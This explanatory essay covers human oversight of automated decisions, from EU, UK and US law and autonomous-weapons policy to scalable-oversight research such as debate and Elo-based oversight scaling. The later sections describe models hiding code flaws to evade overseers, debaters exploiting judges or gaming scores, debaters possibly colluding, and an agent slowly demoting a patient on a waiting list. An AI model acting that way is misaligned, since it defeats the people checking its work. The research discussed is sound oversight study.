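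Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it, and SCHUFA could have refused on the grounds that it had not made the decision. The same reasoning might apply to a company that sells a hiring test or a fraud score.

The court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly", and its test measures the score's influence rather than the quality of the human review. A lender that ignored the score at random in one case in five would draw on it less strongly than one whose staff checked every file and nearly always agreed with it, but it would make worse decisions.

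Britain has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Under the new articles, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, and ministers can add detail later.

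A decision that fails the British test is not necessarily illegal. Unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, an organisation can usually automate it fully if it informs the person affected, lets them respond and gives them access to a human who can reconsider. Critics see this as weaker protection, but it gives companies less reason to employ someone just to approve the machine's decisions and then claim that a person made them.

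### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public services. The company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. These people must also be able to override the output, decide not to use the system, or stop it safely.

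Article 14 also names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Awareness is a modest goal, given the weak evidence that training protects reviewers. There is better evidence for asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the machine's, but Article 14 doesn't require this.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseers took a course, but finding out how many errors they catch would require testing their decisions.

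The strictest rule concerns software that identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer rejects 80% of false matches and 5% of true ones. If their errors are independent, together they will reject 96% of the false matches, but also nearly 10% of the true ones, because either can block a match. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, the second will catch far fewer of the false matches that the first missed.

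National or EU lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, the trade body Leaseurope reports. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply.

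### Human judgment in US weapons policy

The AI Act exempts military systems. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "failure" and "operator" but not "appropriate".

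The directive allows autonomous weapons, although people often assume it requires a human to approve every attack. Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. The reviews aren't required for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons, or for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected.

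Much of the human judgment therefore comes before the battle. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Commanders must follow the law of war and use the weapon as its designers tested it, but within those limits they largely decide where and for how long to send it, and how closely to watch it.

The best defence of the vague wording is that no single level of control suits every weapon. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a staff planning to bomb a building may have days. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term for this reason. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the latest revision missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. Because the wording sets no minimum, it is hard to show that a commander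 used too little judgment.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only proposes targets to a staff, as Maven does. In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a draft law that covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The draft would turn a policy into law but would not clarify what "appropriate" means.

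### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should keep AI under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump promised "joint guardrails" without giving details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin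 but offers few results*, 2026). By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing.

Bessent's wording would allow one person to approve an opening attack and leave software to choose every target in it. The American attack that destroyed the school in Minab would easily have complied, because people reviewed it at several stages.

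Even a vague understanding could be a start, since rivals who accept a principle can later negotiate its meaning. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for humans.

### The dispute over weapons that choose targets

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. It left open whether the rules will be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted work on a treaty to start immediately, as had 163 states in a UN vote the month before.

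The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. In practice, a human would have to judge each use of force against a person. The legal argument for this is strong. An attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh civilian harm against military gain and take precautions, all of which depend on the circumstances at the time. But News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, when or where.

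Campaigners go further and call for meaningful human control, meaning that a person has the information, time and power to judge a use of force rather than merely approve it. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, wants clear human responsibility for every targeting decision, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. Hehir's argument that autonomous weapons can't tell a combatant from a child is too sweeping and will weaken as software improves. Better software should do less to weaken another of Hehir's arguments, that a weapon able to recognise an enemy could also hunt down chosen people or groups for a dictator or a terrorist.

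Defence ministries prefer to spread human judgement across design, testing, rules and command. Britain calls this "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Ministries can argue that a planner with a week makes better decisions than an operator with ten seconds, much as a surgeon can check a robot's plan more carefully before it starts cutting. A rule that requires a live human decision also fails when the enemy cuts the radio link. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators.

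Semafor also quotes a British official as saying that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". That is a reason to expect the rule to put armies that follow it at a disadvantage, but not enough to reject it. Armies already accept some limits that their enemies break, such as the ban on chemical weapons.

The disagreement is largely about whether a decision made in advance can replace one made at the time. It can if the situation is predictable. A commander who sends a weapon to attack warships in an empty stretch of sea for an hour knows roughly what it will find, whereas nobody can know who will be walking through a town.

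The table applies each standard to two invented cases. In the first, an officer takes one minute to approve 50 targets that software has proposed. In the second, a commander sends a drone with no radio link into empty desert to destroy any tank it finds within an hour.

| Standard | 50 targets in a minute | Drone in the desert |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Software probably not covered | Allowed after senior review |
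| Bessent's wording | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| ICRC's proposed ban | Not covered, since a person approves each target | Restricted, but perhaps allowed |
| Meaningful human control | Not satisfied | Disputed |

Giving the officer a minute to decide is probably more dangerous than using the drone, but most of the standards focus on the drone. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

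### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies also legitimise flawed systems. Both the agency and the vendor can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

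Green wants to move the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. An agency that would not run a system without a reviewer should have to show that the reviewer fixes the problems that make one necessary. The public would then review and approve the plan.

The evidence on bail judges and hiring managers mostly supports Green's doubts about reviewers, though some reviewers help, including about a tenth of those judges. A harder objection to Green's rule is that delay also harms people. If caseworkers get 5% of decisions wrong and an algorithm would get 2% wrong, every month spent gathering evidence means three more wrong decisions per 100 cases. A fair version of the rule would also require evidence about the existing human process, which few agencies have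 ever had to defend with error rates.

### Should a person decide when the machine is more accurate?

Suppose a benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year with those error rates. Caseworkers would get 5,000 wrong and the algorithm 2,000. Requiring caseworkers to decide would cause 3,000 more errors a year, so there must be good reasons for requiring it.

Some arguments for requiring a human decision-maker concern dignity. A person who refuses a claim can understand what the refusal will mean for the claimant, and many people feel they are owed that understanding. The argument is strongest in war, where opponents of autonomous weapons hold that nobody should die because a sensor reading matched a profile. But if the machine would kill fewer civilians, requiring a human decision for the sake of dignity would mean that more civilians die. Some philosophers accept this because they think certain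 decisions are wrong to delegate, whatever the results. Others would ask which system the people at risk would choose.

The dignity argument also fails to justify much existing oversight, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds rejecting an insurance claim shows the patient no more respect than a computer would.

A right of appeal can provide some of what people want from a human decision, with fewer errors than if humans decided every case. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and wrongly approves another 1,000. Half of those wrongly refused appeal, and caseworkers correct 400 of those refusals. Another 2,000 people appeal against correct refusals, and caseworkers wrongly approve 100 of them. Everyone who appealed has had a human hearing, and total errors have fallen from 2,000 to 1,700.

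Appeals work only if people know they can appeal, are well enough to do it, and are challenging a decision that can be reversed. A benefits office can later pay a claim it wrongly refused, but an appeal cannot undo a missile strike or the removal of a healthy organ. The case for human review beforehand is therefore strongest for irreversible decisions, provided the reviewer has a real chance of catching the error.

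Accountability is a weaker reason to have a person decide each case. Someone should explain the decision, compensate the victim and fix the system, but a company or ministry can do this without a person approving each decision. The SCHUFA ruling already places duties on the organisation that produces the score. Naming an individual decision-maker can also help the organisation avoid blame.

### The moral crumple zone

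In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them from growing complacent while monitoring the car. Human operators blamed for an automated system's failures are often partly at fault, as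 this driver was, but they carry an unfair share of the blame.

A surgeon could end up in the same position. If a robot follows a bad plan that the surgeon had an hour to study, it is reasonable to hold the surgeon partly responsible. If the robot suddenly moves 25 millimetres before anyone can react, the surgeon has no chance to use the legal right to stop it, and the manufacturer or hospital should answer for the injury. The law doesn't always divide responsibility this way. American courts generally let makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. A 2024 EU directive on product liability makes it easier to hold manufacturers liable. It covers software, so an injured patient can claim against the maker of a defective program without proving that the maker was careless.

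Oversight rules might add to the problem. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. A manufacturer could therefore protect itself by writing a long manual that no busy doctor could follow in full.

A targeting officer's honest mistake is usually not a war crime, because the main offences require intent or knowledge. The state may still owe compensation, but any punishment is usually left to military discipline, which can easily fall on whoever approved the target last. An officer with 20 seconds and one database entry had little chance of finding an error. More of the responsibility belongs to those who set the pace, kept the records in separate systems or cut the staff who checked for civilians.

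People who did have control can also use Elish's idea as an excuse. If commanders in the Iran war set aside alerts about outdated intelligence to save time, as CNN reported, they had a warning and could have acted on it.

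## How a weaker judge can check a stronger machine

A club player who checks a chess engine by looking for better moves will mostly replace good moves with worse ones. Anyone who supervises a machine that is better at the job faces the same problem. But when the engine reports a forced checkmate in three moves, the player can confirm it by going through the opponent's replies, even if they could never have found it themselves. They can't do this for a quiet pawn move that only helps forty moves later. People who supervise stronger machines therefore look for claims they can check directly, and try to limit the damage when they can't check.

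### When checking is easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find, if someone writes them out in enough detail. In the programming language Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a program confirms that it does. Checking the steps takes no insight, so the program can check the work of a far better mathematician, human or machine.

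The company Axiom Math applied this method to the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra, geometry and number theory that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's AI agents translated the work's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of computer-checked code. The theorems build on one another, so the agents had to keep every connection between them intact.

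Some proofs are too long for people to read line by line. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 36,000 hours, or 18 working years.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it. The statement can be short even when the proof is very long. Scientific American puts the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the theorem in Lean in a few lines, but it also has to define the groups the theorem mentions, including 26 exceptions that fit no general family.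 If one of those definitions were wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

Someone also has to check what the proof assumes. Van Doorn wanted only to state the theorem, so he allowed an extra axiom that lets the user skip any proof. With that axiom, Lean would accept any theorem, true or false. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that the Fermat proof uses only the standard axioms and that a separate program confirmed it proves the intended statement. Mereja also reports that a bug briefly allowed Lean to accept a false proof in summer 2026. People therefore need to check Lean as well, but its core is far smaller than the proofs it checks.

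Formal checking finds gaps in the logic but misses mistakes in how the problem was stated. Instead of reading arguments, people have to state exactly what the machine should prove, which is harder outside mathematics. Mehta mentions French researchers who used the technique to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A proof can show that such software follows the rules, but not that a claimant really has three children or that the rules are fair.

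A surgical plan has no such checker because whether it is right depends on facts outside the plan. A program can confirm that a cut stays 5 millimetres from an artery on the scan, but not that the artery is still there or that the patient will recover. It can also confirm that every site on a target list is labelled as military, as the school in Minab was, but not that the label is correct.

### Debate and AI critics

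When no program can check a whole answer, a second AI might find a part that a person can check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner.

Suppose a machine supports a plan with a 1,000-step argument, and one step is false. A judge who has time to check only one step, chosen at random, has one chance in 1,000 of finding the error. An opponent who knows where the error is can point to it, and the judge then has to check only that step. This works if it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

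Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in five experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half started with a false belief about the topic. In the basic version, participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

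Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned it, true or false. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. The debate result is encouraging but modest, since guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. Groups reached 65.3% accuracy when the researchers weighted each person's vote by their confidence. Having people discuss the question after the debate did not help. When participants rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts reached that level. An organisation could act on those verdicts and look for more evidence on the rest.

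AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy did not change significantly for most of the other AI judges.

Adding more AI judges did not reliably help either. Carro and colleagues gave some judges false beliefs and had panels of seven discuss each debate. Panels of different models handled disagreement better than panels of identical ones. When the models were identical, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6%. When the models differed, they abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%.

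In a simpler arrangement, one model answers a question, another criticises the answer and a weaker one judges it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried this on programming and logic problems with five combinations of models. In three of them, judges who heard from a critic rejected 7 to 10 more of every 100 wrong answers than judges who heard only the first model defend itself. Both groups of judges rejected about the same share of right answers.

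In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked less for itself, which looks like automation bias in a machine. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one.

A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Using a critic therefore takes little effort, at least for code and logic. A critic of a program can point to something definite, such as an input that makes it fail, whereas a critic of a surgical plan may only be able to offer another opinion.

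Debate finds errors that one side can expose with evidence the judge can check, but it misses errors that both sides share. It is also unreliable when the judge can't check the evidence, because AI's false claims persuade people about as well as its true ones, and the judge may reward the more persuasive side. Carro and colleagues describe earlier work in which debaters trained to win learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, though other work found that training with debate made models less likely to game their scores. A human judge in this system rules on disputed points instead of whole cases. Someone also has to keep testing whether the critics are good enough to be useful.

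### Estimating the chance that oversight succeeds

In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. An overseer may do better, because catching a mistake or a trick takes different skills from playing well. Similarly, a bank clerk can spot a forged note without being able to forge one.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings to estimate how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. Language models played four games in which one model tries to evade the other's oversight. In one game, the first model hides a flaw in a computer program and the second inspects the code. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an evader. The usual Elo formula converts the difference between the overseer's rating and the evader's into the overseer's chance of success.

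The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

The model also covers chains of oversight, in which a trusted machine checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an evader of equal general ability, so it succeeds 91% of the time, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a machine's ratings as both overseer and evader. Against a machine 400 points more capable, the overseer has no advantage and succeeds 50% of the time. If it instead checks a machine 200 points stronger, and that machine checks the final one, each check has a 76% chance of success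 and both succeed 58% of the time. With four 100-point steps, the chance falls to 52%, because every check has to succeed.

For a 400-point gap in general capability, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 9.4% to 13.5% in three of the games, even with the best number of steps. Debate reached 51.7%, only slightly more than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

These figures are rough guides at best. The models were much weaker than today's, and they were following instructions to deceive, which may differ from deceiving without being told to. The chain assumes that a machine that passes its check can be trusted. The debate game assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but capable ones might cooperate to fool the judge. A good rating could also hide a blind spot like KataGo's.

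The approach is still useful for deciding how much stronger a machine can safely be than its overseer. It measures how often an overseer misses the tricks in the test, but provides little evidence about honest mistakes or tricks nobody thought to include. People who rely on it spend their time designing games and testing overseers before anyone uses the machine.

### Limits set in advance

Someone who can't tell whether a machine's choice is best may still know which choices would be dangerous. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists safety limits for Nolla Health's acne software. The software may prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. If a patient has a severe reaction, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, pause automatic prescribing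 and go back to having physicians review everything.

People can apply these limits without being better than the software at treating acne. They can also apply the conditions on the rabbit-surgery robot's electric current without being better than the robot at surgery.

Limits stop errors that people foresaw and that software can detect, but not a bad choice within the permitted range, such as an acne cream for a patient who has a different skin disease. They can also fail if the facts are wrong, as when a patient who doesn't know she is pregnant passes the check. Each limit turns away some patients whom the software would have treated well.

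Another kind of limit requires human approval only for steps that nobody can undo, as in the mouse-brain experiment. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 steps a day in a hospital's computer system, and 20 of them are irreversible, such as sending a patient's records to an outside company. At five minutes a step, reviewing every step would take 83 hours of work a day, while reviewing only the irreversible ones would take 100 minutes.

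Deciding which steps belong among the 20 is the hard part. An agent could move a cancer patient down a waiting list by one place every day. A person could reverse any of these changes but could not undo the patient's six-month wait. People who set limits therefore have to consider sequences of actions as well as single ones, and revise the rules when something unexpected happens.

### Auditing a sample

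An auditor can let the machine act and check a random sample of its decisions afterwards. If the machine is wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that n random cases include at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a machine makes errors in 1% of its decisions, an auditor has to check 299 randomly chosen decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The number grows quickly as errors become rarer or the auditor less skilled.

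| Error rate | Cases needed if the auditor recognises every error | Cases needed if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 | About 120 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 600 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 6,000 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | About 600,000 |

Audits suit a weaker judge because they leave more time for each case. Reviewers with 300 hours could spend 36 seconds on each of 30,000 cases, or an hour on each case in a sample of 300. In an hour, a doctor can phone the patient, order a test or ask a specialist.

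Audits find common errors and gradual decline in performance, but they easily miss errors concentrated in a small group. If all the errors occur in a group that makes up 2% of patients, a sample of 300 will include only about six patients from that group. Auditors should therefore deliberately check more cases from groups they worry about, though a larger sample won't reveal errors they can't recognise.

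An audit also comes too late if a single error is a catastrophe, such as a mistaken strike that kills people a month before an audit sample reveals it. A clean record doesn't offer much reassurance in advance either. Engels and colleagues cite an American safety limit for aircraft of less than one fatality per 100,000 hours. By the table's arithmetic, showing that a machine met such a standard would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. Small risks also add up, so a machine with a 1% chance of disaster per use has an even chance of causing one within 69 uses.

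This objection is right about audits of outcomes, but people can also audit the information a machine relies on before it acts. Suppose 2% of the sites in a target database had the wrong label. Checking 300 random entries against recent satellite images would almost certainly reveal at least one error. The check would not identify the other wrong labels, but it would give commanders a strong reason to recheck the list before using it. An irreversible step still needs a safeguard in place beforehand, either a fixed limit or a person with the time and information to refuse.

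### Staged release in Utah

Utah's acne pilot combines limits, human approval and audits in three stages. For the first 100 patients, state rules require two physicians to independently approve each prescription in advance. For the next 400, physicians review prescriptions afterward. The software can enter this second stage only if it has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed none of the cases it is supposed to block or refer. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month and immediately review every reported adverse event or disagreement.

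Staged release catches common errors while few patients are exposed to them, but it can easily miss rare ones. If the software makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 200, the chance that it makes none is 61% for the first 100 patients and 8% for the first 500. The early stages will also miss harm that takes a year to appear, and a software update could introduce errors that earlier patients never faced.

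A monthly check of 10% of prescriptions could be thorough or nearly useless, depending on how many there are. Physicians would check 300 out of 3,000 prescriptions but only ten out of 100, and if 1% of prescriptions were wrong, ten checks would have only about a 10% chance of including an error. A minimum number of checks would be a better rule than a percentage alone.

Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of the software's accuracy. If physicians are right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question, software that was always right would agree with them 95% of the time and only just pass. Software that made exactly the same mistakes they did would score 100%.

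The Doctronic prescription-renewal pilot in Utah has this problem. In its first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Slides from the State of Utah report that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. At that point, agreement can't show whether the software is better or worse than a physician. To find out, the state would need to track patients' outcomes or have a panel of specialists settle the disputed cases.

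Utah has changed the Doctronic pilot's rules. At first the software could move to the second stage after 250 renewals in total, so easy renewals could have qualified it for that stage even for riskier drugs. Now each group of medications needs its own 250 renewals. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had signed a letter of concern about that pilot. Nolla met the board before starting its own pilot, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Because the board chooses the physician, the checks are more independent of the company whose product they assess.

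The rule that returns every prescription to physicians for review after a severe reaction will become harder to follow as the service grows. If two physicians each spent three minutes on a prescription, reviewing 100 a month would take ten hours of physician time, and reviewing 10,000 would take 1,000 hours. A company with only enough physicians for the monthly audit would have to turn away most of its patients.
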